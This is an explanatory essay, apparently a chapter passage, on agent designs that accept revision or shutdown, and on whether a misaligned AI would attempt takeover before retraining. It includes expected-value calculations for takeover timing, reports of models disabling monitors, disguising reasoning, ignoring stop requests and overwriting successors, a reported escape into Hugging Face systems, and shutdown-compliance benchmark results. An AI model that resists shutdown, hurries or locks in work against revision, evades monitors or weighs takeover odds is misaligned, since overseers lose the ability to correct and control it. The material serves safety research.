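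For deletion and publication, the principal can require approval just before the irreversible step. If the archive's owner takes half a day to answer and the agent has to wait each time, ten separate requests add five days. To ask only once, the agent has to leave all the deletions until the end. It should also tell the owner plainly that the files have no other copy, because an owner who thinks the request is routine may approve it without checking.

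Delayed deletion lets an agent finish its work without waiting for approval. The agent marks the originals for deletion, and the system erases them after thirty days unless the owner objects. The originals take up storage until then, and the delay protects only an owner who changes their mind within the thirty days. This approach works less well for publication, because readers may copy a document within minutes. The agent can prepare a private draft at full speed, but it still has to wait for someone to approve the release.

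## How agent designs with revisable goals treat future revisions

Staged payments and delayed deletion are external safeguards for a principal. Some researchers have instead tried to design agents that have no reason to resist a revision. They mostly ask whether an agent would interfere with the revision, for example by blocking its stop button, and seldom ask whether it would hurry or lock in its work beforehand. But they define exactly what each agent maximises, so readers can often infer whether it would.

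### Agents that judge the future by their present goal

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, examine agents that try to maximise their total reward, and whose user can change the reward function while they work. If S_t is the state of the world at step t, and Θ_t is the version of the reward function in force at that step, a standard agent maximises

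Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

This agent can gain by tampering, because its total goes up if it installs a version that is easy to satisfy. A *current-reward-function agent* has no such incentive. At step k, it judges all later steps by the version it has at step k:

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k), for all t after k

The agent may still end up undoing its own work, since its later actions will serve whichever version of its reward function is in force by then. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent. One predicts that its later actions will serve a changed reward function and plans accordingly. The other plans as if it will always serve its present reward function. These correspond to sophisticated and naive planners, except that the naive agent here may have all the information it needs to foresee the change and still leave it out of its plans. Omohundro's argument that agents will protect their goals applies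 only to the sophisticated agent.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid in which an agent moves rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The user wants diamonds in a goal area, but the reward function mistakenly favours rocks at first. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects the mistake, so that each diamond in the goal area scores +1 per step and each rock −1. Two other squares act as switches that reverse the score for rocks or for diamonds. The agents behave as follows:

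- The standard agent sets both scores to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds.
- The sophisticated agent walks around the user, leaves the switches alone and collects rocks.
- The naive agent neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds.
- A *direct-learning* agent tries to maximise the reward function that the user really intends, which it cannot observe, and treats the user's correction as evidence. If it knows that the user is trustworthy, it visits the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds.

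The direct-learning agent is a deferring agent, and it tries to bring the revision about sooner rather than avoid it. This can also go wrong. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user to learn more about what they want.

### When the update comes at a fixed step

The sophisticated agent avoids the update by walking around the user. It couldn't do this in a variant with no switches where the update arrives at the end of step 6 wherever the agent is. Everitt and colleagues don't analyse this variant, but their definitions imply what each agent would do.

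Say the agent has 20 steps and two ways to collect rocks. The quick way gets one rock into the goal area at step 4, and the thorough way gets two rocks there at step 8. The original reward function gives 17 for one rock from step 4 to step 20 and 26 for two rocks from step 8 to step 20.

The naive agent compares 17 with 26 and starts the thorough plan. When the update arrives, no rock has reached the goal area, and the agent switches to diamonds. The user has lost only six steps of work.

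The sophisticated agent foresees that it will never finish the thorough plan, so that plan is worth nothing to it and it takes the quick way. If its later self would clear the rock out by the end of step 8, the quick way scores 5. The agent can instead take one extra step to push the rock into a corner of the goal area. Because it can push but not pull, nothing can get the rock out of the corner, and the rock scores 1 per step from step 5 to the end, for a total of 16. So the agent pushes the nearer rock into the corner, and the user can't undo it.

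In the original grid, this agent only interfered. When it can't interfere, it pursues the same objective by hurrying and locking in its work. Securing such an agent's stop button therefore solves only part of the principal's problem.

The standard agent does better here than in the original grid. From step 7 it will use the new reward function, so it has good reason to start moving the diamond early and to keep rocks out of corners. It prepares well for the revision only because there are no switches that would let it tamper.

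The direct-learning agent's behavior depends on what it expects to learn from the update. If it is already sure that the user wants diamonds, it collects them from the first step. If it thinks the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, a rock in the corner is worth nothing on average, so it would do better to bring both kinds of object closer to the goal area and delay any irreversible push until after step 6. Everitt and colleagues consider this ability to plan for several possible reward functions an advantage, and suggest that it may make agents more careful about side effects.

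They also describe a *counterfactual* agent, which serves the reward function it would have had if it had followed some safe, fixed policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. In the original grid, the agent can work out that the safe policy would have led the user to favour diamonds, so it collects diamonds. But it may ignore a real update that the user would not have made under the safe policy. Suppose the archive agent's safe policy is to do nothing, and the owner cancels the conversion after seeing damaged files in the first batch. The agent would carry on converting files, because an owner who had seen no converted files would not have cancelled.

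### Safe interruptibility

The naive agent's way of planning comes from *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong. In their setting, an interruption temporarily overrides the agent's choice of action. According to Everitt and colleagues' summary of the definition, an agent is safely interruptible if it acts as would be best if its environment had no interruptions.

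Whether an agent learns to act like this can depend on a detail of its training. Many agents learn by estimating the value Q of each action in each state. After an action that earns reward r and leads to state s′, two common methods revise the estimate towards different targets, where γ is the discount factor:

- Q-learning uses r + γ max Q(s′, a), the value of the best action available in s′.
- SARSA uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), the value of the action that the agent actually takes in s′.

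Forcing the agent to stop in s′ lowers SARSA's target but not Q-learning's. Everitt and colleagues report that some variants of SARSA may naturally produce sophisticated agents, while Q-learning may produce naive ones.

This affects whether an agent hurries, although none of these researchers mentions it. If each step carries a 5 percent chance that people stop the agent for good, a SARSA agent should come to value the hazard model's fast four-step plan above its careful ten-step plan. It would learn to hurry even if nobody told it that people change their minds. A Q-learning agent would value the careful plan at 0.95 and the fast plan at 0.80, so it would work carefully.

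The Q-learning agent works carefully only if it experiences the stop as an override of its own actions. In a forum post, *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, the economist Rubi Hudson objects that safe interruptibility more or less assumes this. It treats human requests as outside the world the agent learns about, so the agent needs an incomplete picture of its own situation. If the archive's owner stopped the conversion by locking the files, a Q-learning agent would learn that files sometimes lock before a long job is done, and so it would learn to finish sooner.

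### Utility indifference

Utility indifference, the compensation scheme that Soares and colleagues examined, combines two utility functions, U_N for normal work and U_S for shutting down. The agent's overall utility is

- U_N if nobody presses the stop button
- U_S + f if somebody does

where f = E[U_N, given no press] − E[U_S, given a press]. The first part of f compensates the agent for the work it can no longer do. The second part cancels whatever it would gain from being shut down, so that it has no reason to get the button pressed. Once everything cancels, the expected utility of an action is just what U_N would give if nobody pressed the button. Soares and colleagues prove that until the agent learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it behaves exactly as if it believed that nobody would. It therefore chooses the careful plan over the fast one, however likely a cancellation is.

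Because the agent judges each action by what happens when nobody presses the button, it gains by causing the button to be pressed when the outcome is bad. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected utility is 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, its expected utility is 10, because the button now stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. They call this "managing the news" and point out that it could lead an agent to take wild gambles.

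An agent that plans only for the case where its owner doesn't cancel the job will often have a reason to take bad risks in delegated work. Suppose the owner cancels any job that visibly goes wrong. A careful method has a 95 percent chance of a result worth 10, and a risky method has a 30 percent chance of a result worth 11. If the owner doesn't cancel, then whichever method the agent used has worked, so the agent compares 10 with 11 and chooses the risky one. It doesn't hurry, but it accepts a 70 percent chance of failure instead of 5 percent.

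In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) separate the aims of indifference and prove results about each. One aim is *effective disbelief*, making an agent act as if some event Z could never happen. They show that giving the agent a constant reward c whenever Z happens, whatever else it has done, achieves this if the agent can't affect the probability of Z.

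This gives a simple way to remove the incentive to hurry. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the owner will cancel on day seven. A fixed-goal agent values the fast plan at 0.80, because it finishes before then, and the careful plan at 0.6 × 0.95, or 0.57. If the agent instead receives a reward of c when the owner cancels, whether or not it has finished, the fast plan is worth 0.4c + 0.48 and the careful plan 0.4c + 0.57. The agent therefore chooses the careful plan for any value of c.

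The proviso is easy to violate. Rewarding the agent when the owner "cancels before the work is finished" violates it, because the agent can make that less likely by finishing sooner. If c is low, the agent has the same reason to hurry as before. Z must be something like "the owner cancels on day seven", which doesn't depend on how fast the agent works.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider an agent whose reward function changes from R to R′ at some step. At the switch, the agent receives a one-off correction equal to the most it could still have earned under R, minus what it now expects to earn under R′. They prove that, with this correction, the agent does what is best for R before the switch and what is best for R′ after it.

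Their example is a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. If the robot maximises its total reward from both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. This earns it 0.99 per guest on average, compared with about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough. The correction makes the robot do the door job properly by stopping it from preparing for its next job. This is desirable at the concert, but in other work a principal might want the agent to prepare.

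### A factory that lobbies to keep its stop button unpressed

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) tested a correction of this kind in a simulated car factory. The agent has perfect foresight and can build ten petrol or ten electric cars per step. Each petrol car earns 2 until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards. Each electric car always earns 1. People will press the button after step 6, but the agent can give up one car's worth of production to lobby for an earlier or later press.

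If lobbying has no effect, the agent builds petrol cars for six steps and then electric ones. It doesn't rush, but only because it already works at full capacity and is rewarded for each car separately. If each round of lobbying delays the button press by 0.2 steps, the agent lobbies once and gains one more step of petrol production. If each round delays it by 1.5 steps or more, the agent keeps lobbying and people never press the button in the factory's 25-step life.

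Holtman found that changing the payoffs could remove this incentive, but only if the balance was exactly right. In one set of simulations, the agent stopped lobbying when electric cars earned 2 each after the press, but lobbied for an earlier press when they earned 3. Holtman therefore added a correction that the agent itself calculates at the press. It equals the value of carrying on under the old rewards minus the value of working under the new ones. With this correction, the agent never lobbied, however effective lobbying was.

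But the corrected agent prepared badly for a press that it could predict exactly:

- At step 6, it stopped production to install equipment that would double its petrol output. People then pressed the button before it had used the equipment once.
- At step 3, it could have given up one step of production to double its electric output. It didn't, although it would build nothing but electric cars from step 7 onwards.
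- It could have prevented a fault that would end electric production at step 10, at the cost of a single car. It let the fault happen and then produced nothing.

The agent could also build a second petrol line. It was indifferent between a line that obeys stop signals and one that doesn't, if both cost the same. When its line could be stopped, it sent the signal only after people pressed the button, so the line built ten more unwanted cars. The uncorrected agent had lobbied to delay the button press, but it sent the signal one step earlier, in time for the press, and avoided those extra cars.

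Holtman tried two remedies. The first was a heavy penalty for any situation where the agent could no longer do a minimum of useful work after a press. With this penalty, the agent prevented the fault and built only a second line that it could stop. But Holtman notes that the penalty would not cover a line that makes petrol engines, because the rewards after the press count only complete cars. The second remedy was to apply only 90 percent of the correction, so that the agent gave some weight to what would happen after the press. The agent then avoided building the unstoppable line, but it also lobbied twice, because giving weight to what follows a revision gives an agent a reason to prevent the revision as well as to prepare for it.

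### Scoring actions as if the agent could refuse updates

Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, starts by giving the agent something that seems unwise, the power to refuse any update for free. It then gives the agent a new goal. The reward for an action a is

- Q(a, refuse) if the agent refuses updates
- Q(a, refuse) + δ if it accepts them

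Q(a, refuse) is the value of action a under the original goal if the agent refused all updates, and δ is a small bonus. The agent maximises only this immediate reward, so future outcomes affect its choice only through Q.

*Corrigibility Transformation* gives the example of an agent on its way to a target. The agent has to cross a square that may trigger a request to shut down, and a button off the route disables such requests. Under the original goal, the best option is to go straight to the target and refuse to shut down. If the agent can't refuse, it detours to press the button. Under the new goal, the detour only wastes time, because Q already assumes that the agent will refuse any request. The bonus then makes it best to go straight to the target and accept any request.

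Hudson proves that the new goal does not reduce the agent's performance before the first update request, and that the agent will let people override an action partway through. Such an agent therefore has no reason to hurry, however likely a revision is.

This applies only to updates that arrive through channels the principal has designated. In one experiment, the agent is meant to block shutdown signals from an unofficial channel while accepting official ones. Suppose the archive's owner has designated a stop button, but a colleague may cancel the agent's password instead. The agent would then have the usual reason to finish before it loses the password.

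Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the new goal in their instructions rather than training them on it. The models had to write code for tasks they could pass only by cheating on the tests, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When Hudson told them they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 percent of the time. With the new goal, this fell to 1 percent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 percent to almost none. They still cheated in 92 percent of cases, but the method is supposed to preserve the original goal, which here was to pass the tests.

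A commenter on Hudson's forum post objected that to estimate Q, a developer first has to train an agent for many steps under the original goal, which may be safe only in a simulation. Hudson replied that a model that already understood the world well would need less of this training, and that the difficulty applies to training any very capable agent.

### POST-agency

Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) sets out the POST proposal, under which an agent has preferences only between histories of equal length. Such an agent has no reason to give anything up to prolong its life by resisting shutdown.

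The restriction doesn't remove every reason to interfere. If the owner cancels the conversion and gives the agent other work, the agent runs for as long as it otherwise would have. A fixed-goal POST agent could therefore prefer that the owner never cancels, and have a reason to lock in its work.

POST agents may also hurry, because they try to do well in short histories as well as long ones. Suppose an agent will run for either five steps or twenty. In five steps, a fast plan is worth 0.80 and a careful plan is worth nothing. In twenty steps, the fast plan is still worth 0.80, but the careful plan is worth 0.95. Each plan is better for one length, so the agent needs another rule to choose between them.

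One option is to give each length a fixed weight, regardless of how likely it is. With equal weights, the fast plan scores 0.80 and the careful plan 0.475, so the agent hurries. It hurries even if the chance of a shutdown after step 5 is only 1 percent. In that case, an ordinary fixed-goal agent would value the careful plan at 0.94 and choose it. *Corrigibility Transformation* similarly objects that POST agents treat a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed, which can reduce their performance.

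Thornley and colleagues train agents in this way with a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing histories of the same length. The agent does best if it varies the length at random and works effectively at each length. Simple agents in grid worlds learned to do both. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) took the approach further with reinforcement-learning agents and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. Because the training also rewards effective work in short histories, it probably would not discourage haste.

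### The cost of planning as if nothing will change

The table compares the designs. All the answers about hurrying are inferences, as are most of those about lock-in.

| Design | Reason to interfere | Reason to hurry | Reason to lock in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current reward function, sophisticated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Current reward function, naive | No | No | No |
| Direct learning | Only to learn more | Only to reach the update | No |
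| Safe interruptibility | Not if revisions only override its actions | Not if revisions only override its actions | Not if revisions only override its actions |
| Utility indifference | Sometimes, to "manage the news" | No | No |
| Corrigibility transformation | Only against undesignated channels | Only against undesignated channels | Only against undesignated channels |
| POST-agency | Only against revisions that leave it running | Yes, if short histories carry enough weight | Yes, against revisions that leave it running |

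In four of the designs (the naive agent, safe interruptibility, utility indifference and the corrigibility transformation), the agent plans as if no revision will come. This removes its reason to hurry, but also any reason to keep the work easy to change. In the archive, such an agent would take the full ten days and compare every file. But it would delete each folder's originals as it went if that saved a little storage, even if it could predict that the owner would cancel on day seven. When the owner cancelled, the agent would stop at once, but more than half the originals would already be gone.

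Soares and colleagues prove a strong version of this for utility indifference. The agent will choose an action that is even slightly better for normal work, however much harm that action would do after a shutdown. For example, an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery would make no effort to ensure that the machines stop safely when someone presses the shutdown button.

*Corrigibility Transformation* acknowledges that an agent may do significant damage before anyone asks it to stop, and may unintentionally make shutdown harder. Hudson answers that the principal can address these problems in the original goal, for instance by rewarding the agent for keeping people informed and for being safe to shut down. The archive's owner could include "keep the originals for thirty days" in the instruction. This works well for problems the owner foresees, but many revisions happen because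 the owner overlooked something.

Everitt and colleagues suggest a combination that relies less on the owner's foresight. The agent learns directly what the user intends, so it plans for several possible goals and has a reason to keep its options open. But it plans as if the learning process itself will never change, so it has no reason to resist if the user replaces that process with a fixed reward function. As with any agent that defers to people, its caution depends on how well it judges its own uncertainty.

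Thorstad objects that designs meant to solve the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" by making agents worse at their work. Whether that loss is justified depends on how likely agents without these designs are to resist shutdown, and Thorstad thinks the evidence for dangerous resistance is weak. POST-agency seems vulnerable to this objection, since Hudson also thinks it can reduce performance. Hudson offers an answer for the corrigibility transformation, with a theorem showing that it does not reduce performance before the first update request. Performance may even improve, because the agent no longer uses resources to prevent updates.

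But the theorem covers only the period before the first request, and part of the loss comes later. In Holtman's factory, ignoring discounting, the corrected agent earns 120 in the six steps before the press and 190 in the nineteen steps after it, for a total of 310. An agent that spent step 3 doubling its electric output would earn only 100 before the press but 380 after it, for a total of 480. The corrected agent is therefore ahead by 20 at the press but behind by 170 at the end. The corrigibility transformation would also lead an agent not to invest, because it too scores the investment as if petrol production could continue. Thorstad's objection is therefore strongest where principals change their minds often and preparation is valuable. If revisions are rare, or the agent can switch to new work without preparing, the tax may be close to zero.

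## Whether a misaligned AI would act before it is retrained

These designs assume that developers can choose what an agent tries to achieve. Training might instead produce a *misaligned* AI system, one with goals that its developers didn't intend and don't know about. They may retrain it because they notice something wrong or for unrelated reasons. They may also replace it with a better model or abandon the project. If the system has a fixed goal, it would have reason to avoid all of these outcomes.

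A common fear is that a misaligned AI would behave well until it was strong enough to take control from people. But by then its goals may have changed, or it may no longer be in use. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that classic arguments about AI risk depend heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily. Without that assumption, the AI has a harder decision about whether and when to try.

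### A poor chance now or a better one later

Suppose a system would succeed in taking control with probability p if it tried now, and with probability P if it tried after the next round of training. Its present goals survive that round with probability s. If success is worth 1 to it and everything else is worth 0, it does better to act now when

p > sP

Suppose a misaligned AI has a 5 percent chance of succeeding if it acts now and a 40 percent chance if it acts later. Waiting gives it better odds unless its goals have less than a 12.5 percent chance of surviving retraining in the meantime. This is the same choice between a fast plan and a careful one as in the hazard model, except that the risk of waiting is retraining rather than cancellation.

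The system might also wait several rounds before acting. In the table, which uses invented numbers, its chance of success rises with each round until it levels off at 18 percent. The last three columns multiply that chance by the probability that its goals have lasted until that round.

| Rounds waited | Chance of success | Value if 90% survive each round | Value if 60% survive | Value if 20% survive |
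|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 4% | 3.6% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 10% | 8.1% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 15% | 10.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 18% | 11.8% | 2.3% | under 0.1% |

The system waits four rounds if its goals are durable, two if they are less durable, and not at all if training usually changes them. The more training disrupts its goals, the weaker the system is when it acts. *Preparing for a warning shot* draws the same conclusion about real models, because companies often retrain and replace them. A model that expects its values to change before it can take over might make a clumsy or partial attempt.

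More disruptive training does not always lead to more attempts. With 90 percent survival, the goals have a 66 percent chance of lasting until the system is ready to act. With 60 percent survival, the chance falls to 36 percent, because training usually changes the goals first. With 20 percent survival, the system acts immediately. If training replaces one unwanted goal with another, the changed system faces the same choice.

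The best-supported premise is that models don't last. The median public model from OpenAI or Anthropic has stayed in service for about a year and a half, and most internal research versions have much shorter lives. Some evidence also suggests that models will act to avoid being changed or replaced. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, lists laboratory cases, including a variant of OpenAI's o1 model that tried to overwrite its successor. But these cases don't show a model comparing its chances now with its chances after retraining. It is conjecture that a system would have a lasting goal, estimate p, P and s, and act on the result, and nobody knows what those numbers would be for a real system.

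### Whether early attempts would make people safer

In the archive, haste harms the owner, who wants the job done well. A developer wants a takeover to fail, so a misaligned AI's haste may help the developer. In the example, the chance that the system eventually takes control falls from 11.8 percent to 3.6 percent and then to 1 percent as its goals become less durable. These figures leave out the damage a failed attempt could do and what people might learn from it.

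*Preparing for a warning shot* defines a warning shot as a public display of misalignment that falls short of an existential catastrophe. It argues that governments tend to react to events rather than anticipate them, so rules that are politically impossible today might become possible after a visible failure, but it warns that people could draw the wrong lessons. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* argues that a premature attack by a flawed AI could frighten countries into cooperating, and so foil the plans of more intelligent systems. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* is more pessimistic and finds it quite plausible that no warning shot will produce an adequate response.

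A real case has since shown that a warning can change what a company does, at least for a while. In July 2026, during internal security tests, OpenAI models got around the controls that isolated them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) called this a "warning shot". OpenAI quarantined the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of the model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

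In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, also calls the incident a major warning shot, but thinks it might be the last clear one because later systems could hide what they did better. The incident provides little evidence about whether the prospect of retraining makes AIs hurry, because Cotra reports that the agents were trying to defeat their test's automated scorer, not to escape retraining.

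Early failed attempts by misaligned AIs could also give people false confidence. A commenter on the forum post *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* suggests that the first systems to try will be those that most overestimate their chances, and that these will tend to be less capable. If so, beating them would be poor evidence that people could beat a system with better judgment. Developers would presumably train later models not to do what the first ones did. If this training removes the visible behavior but leaves the goals, the remaining misaligned systems will be those that wait before acting.

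### Whether the goals would survive

A system has less reason to hurry if it expects its goals to survive training. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines an argument that a misaligned model's goals would survive if it already tries as hard as it can to score well in training, because it wants to keep those goals and gain power later. According to the argument, changing the model's goals would not raise its score, so training should improve its skills and leave its goals alone.

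Carlsmith doubts that training would improve an agent's skills without also changing its goals. In Carlsmith's example, a trillionaire offers an altruist billions of dollars to stack bricks in the desert for a million years. Throughout, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to reinforce whatever led to better stacking. If the argument were right, the altruist would finish with the same values and great skill at stacking bricks. Carlsmith thinks the altruist might well come to love good brickwork and be revolted by bad brickwork.

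A model's goals could also drift during training. A model that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to make staples have the same reason to score well, so training doesn't keep either goal fixed. Carlsmith credits this point to Katja Grace, and guesses that a paperclip-maker that knew it would become a staple-maker wouldn't play along with training. It would then have no reason to wait, but acting now would be no more likely to succeed.

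But the goals don't have to survive intact for waiting to be the better choice. A paperclip-maker might become a maker of blue paperclips, which would waste some resources on paint but still produce paperclips. In the first example, suppose training is certain to alter the system's goals, but the system values success by the altered goals half as much as success by its present ones. Waiting is then worth 20 percent, four times as much as acting now. Carlsmith finds it plausible that models would tolerate some change, but isn't sure how large the changes would be. If training pushes hard towards the highest possible score, they could be large enough to turn the altruist into someone who cares only about bricks. These are arguments from analogy and don't provide a value for s.

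### Whether successors would share the goals

Replacement matters less to a system if the next model will want the same things. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) considers three ways this could work out for an early misaligned AI, and thinks none of them is very promising:

- The successor might have similar goals by default. This hardly helps if the early AI's goals refer to itself, and developers could make similar goals less likely by changing the training data.
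- The successor might reward the early AI for helping it to gain power. But the two can't make an agreement in advance, because the successor doesn't exist yet.
- The early AI might shape its successor's goals. But its developers failed to give it the goals they wanted, and it would have to do better in secret with less feedback.

Salib's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) argues that AIs would fear more capable AIs for the same reasons people do. Suppose a system trained to make paperclips comes to value bending metal. It trains a better system with the same reward, which discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The new system makes more paperclips, but the old one wanted bent metal and now has a stronger rival for the metal supply.

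Salib expects AIs to recognise this danger first, then become able to build better systems, and only later become able to control those systems' goals. If so, an AI at roughly human level would prefer to pause. Salib notes that GPT-4 could already explain the danger, but explaining a danger is different from acting on it. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* makes a similar case and observes that models already help to create their own replacements, which companies then discard. The models may do this work because they lack the lasting goals Salib has in mind, or because they have no good way to refuse.

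One commenter on that post describes a tabletop exercise in which people played misaligned AIs, and the AIs declined to improve themselves because they didn't expect to control the result. The exercise shows what people find persuasive in the role, but not what an AI would do. Another commenter replies that an AI, like human developers, might go ahead because a competitor's AI will do the work if it refuses. A third thinks an AI could improve itself in small steps and keep most of its goals.

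If Salib is right, a misaligned system can't rely on its successors and has less reason to wait. It still might not try to take control, because it could decline to help build those successors instead. If people build them without its help, it again has to choose between a poor chance of taking control now and being replaced later.

### Goals that end with the task

Retraining next month doesn't threaten a system that cares only about finishing today's task. Carlsmith therefore treats goals that extend beyond the current training episode as a separate requirement for scheming. A model could have strange and harmful goals without meeting this requirement.

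The July incident seems to fit that description better than it fits the argument about retraining, since the agents were mostly trying to pass a test. However, Cotra found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others, so their aims extended at least slightly beyond their own scores. That is still far from a plan to preserve a goal over years of retraining. A system with a narrow goal can still be unsafe, as Hugging Face discovered, but it would hurry to act before its task ended, regardless of what happened to it afterwards.

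### When failure is worse than replacement

The formula p > sP counts quiet replacement and a failed attempt as equally worthless. If replacement is worth r to the system and a failed attempt, now or later, is worth f, it does better to act now when

p + (1 − p)f > s(P + (1 − P)f) + (1 − s)r

In the first example, the goals have a 10 percent chance of surviving. If replacement and failure are both worth nothing to the system (r and f are zero), acting now is worth 5 percent and waiting 4 percent, so the system acts. If replacement is worth 2 percent as much as success, waiting is worth 5.8 percent and the system waits. But if failure is also worth 2 percent, acting is worth 6.9 percent and waiting 5.9 percent, so the system acts. When the chances of success are this small, the decision can depend on whether failure would leave the system worse off than replacement.

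Carlsmith argues that if the altruist were trapped in the desert and sure that any escape would fail, stacking bricks could still be the best option, because the machine might alter their brain even more after an escape attempt.

When OpenAI stopped running the model behind most of the July incident, some people argued online that future models would learn that if they misbehave at all, they may as well do so on a large scale, since the penalty is the same. But companies soon stop running well-behaved models too, so being switched off isn't a special punishment. This doesn't entirely answer the worry, because a system that will be switched off anyway has less to lose by misbehaving.

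A misaligned AI facing retirement has something to lose by acting if retirement isn't final. A company that keeps a model's weights can run it again, and a later and safer society might give some weight to what the model wanted. A model that cared about this would have reason not to try to take over, and to hope that no other AI did. OpenAI kept the weights of the July model even after a serious incident. It is unknown whether any current model's goals make it care about being stored.

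Redwood Research proposes giving a misaligned AI more reason not to attempt a takeover. A company would offer to donate to a foundation that serves the AI's interests in return for help, such as revealing that it is misaligned. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports the hope that an AI that could attempt a takeover but might fail would cooperate if offered such a deal. The main difficulty is that the AI may not believe people will pay.

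Without such an offer, an early AI might still do nothing dramatic. Redwood Research imagines a misaligned model in 2028 that would take control if it could, but judges its chances to be poor. It secretly sabotages some safety research, but never attempts a takeover during its short deployment because it finds no opportunity worth the risk of getting caught. Its developers never learn that it was misaligned. Nine months later they deploy a more capable misaligned model, which leads to a takeover.

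## How AI agents respond to stop requests in unfinished tasks

The case for acting before retraining depends on guesses about what a future system would want, but it is easier to observe how current agents respond when told to stop mid-task. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting on her email. It started deleting her inbox without confirming. Fortune (2026) quotes her as writing, "I couldn't stop it from my phone." She had to run to the computer that hosted it.

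According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue repeatedly told the agent to stop. She later said the agent had lost her original instruction during context compaction, when software shortens a long conversation to make room for more. The agent may therefore have been missing the instruction rather than resisting it. A single incident rarely shows which of these happened, but researchers can repeat a controlled test thousands of times.

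### Turning records of past work into tests

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn any record of an agent's work into a test by cutting it off at some point, inserting a request to stop, and seeing what a model does next. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature that shows whether the request came from the trusted operator. Postponing, refusing and carrying on with the task all count as non-compliance.

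The records come from three sets of software tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of bugs in real open-source programs, and Terminal-Bench 2 of jobs that an agent does by typing commands. SWE-chat contains recordings of developers working with coding agents. Biyani and colleagues took 50 tasks or sessions from each set and used six requests, all of which order the agent to stop immediately:

- a plain order to stop
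- an emergency halt from a human overseer
- a production failure that needs the agent's resources
- a shutdown signal from a scheduler
- a notice that the team that wanted the work has cancelled it and will not merge the changes
- a warning that the agent has used 95 percent of its token budget, the amount of text it may process

They inserted each request at ten positions per task and tested seven models, which makes 63,000 tests.

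### How often agents carried on

Agents failed to comply with stop requests in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat. The table gives the percentage for each model. The last two columns come from a smaller set of runs in which agents could not check who sent the request.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, no check |
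|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 16.0 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 11.0 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 23.0 |

An agent that rarely defies stop requests on one kind of task may defy them more often on another. Qwen was about thirteen times as likely to defy a request on Terminal-Bench as on SWE-bench, although the two benchmarks also differ in how the agent receives the request and how the software scores its reply.

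Uncertainty about the sender explains only some of the non-compliance. On SWE-chat, 61 percent of the non-compliant responses came after the signature check had confirmed the request, compared with 25 percent on SWE-bench and 11 percent on Terminal-Bench. When agents on SWE-chat didn't comply, they usually said they were postponing or refusing. On the other two, most non-compliant agents just issued their next command, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed most cases there.

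The runs without a signature check suggest that verification helps a good deal, but the comparison is rough because the two kinds of run are scored differently. An empty or garbled reply counts as no decision in the main runs and as non-compliance in the runs without a check. If both counted every reply other than a stop as non-compliance, Qwen's non-compliance rate on Terminal-Bench would be 26 percent with the check and 47.5 percent without it. Without the check, Fable 5's rate would rise from 6 to 23 percent, while DeepSeek's would fall from 28.5 to 6.7 percent.

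An agent also has some reason to ignore a stop request it can't verify. The archive's owner would not want the conversion to halt because an old file happened to contain the words "terminate immediately". Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop requests in files and query results that agents read during their work. Gemini stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, Grok for 15, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none.

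### The reasons agents gave

A separate language model gave each non-compliant response one label based on the agent's stated reason. The figures below are percentages of the labelled responses in the main runs.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
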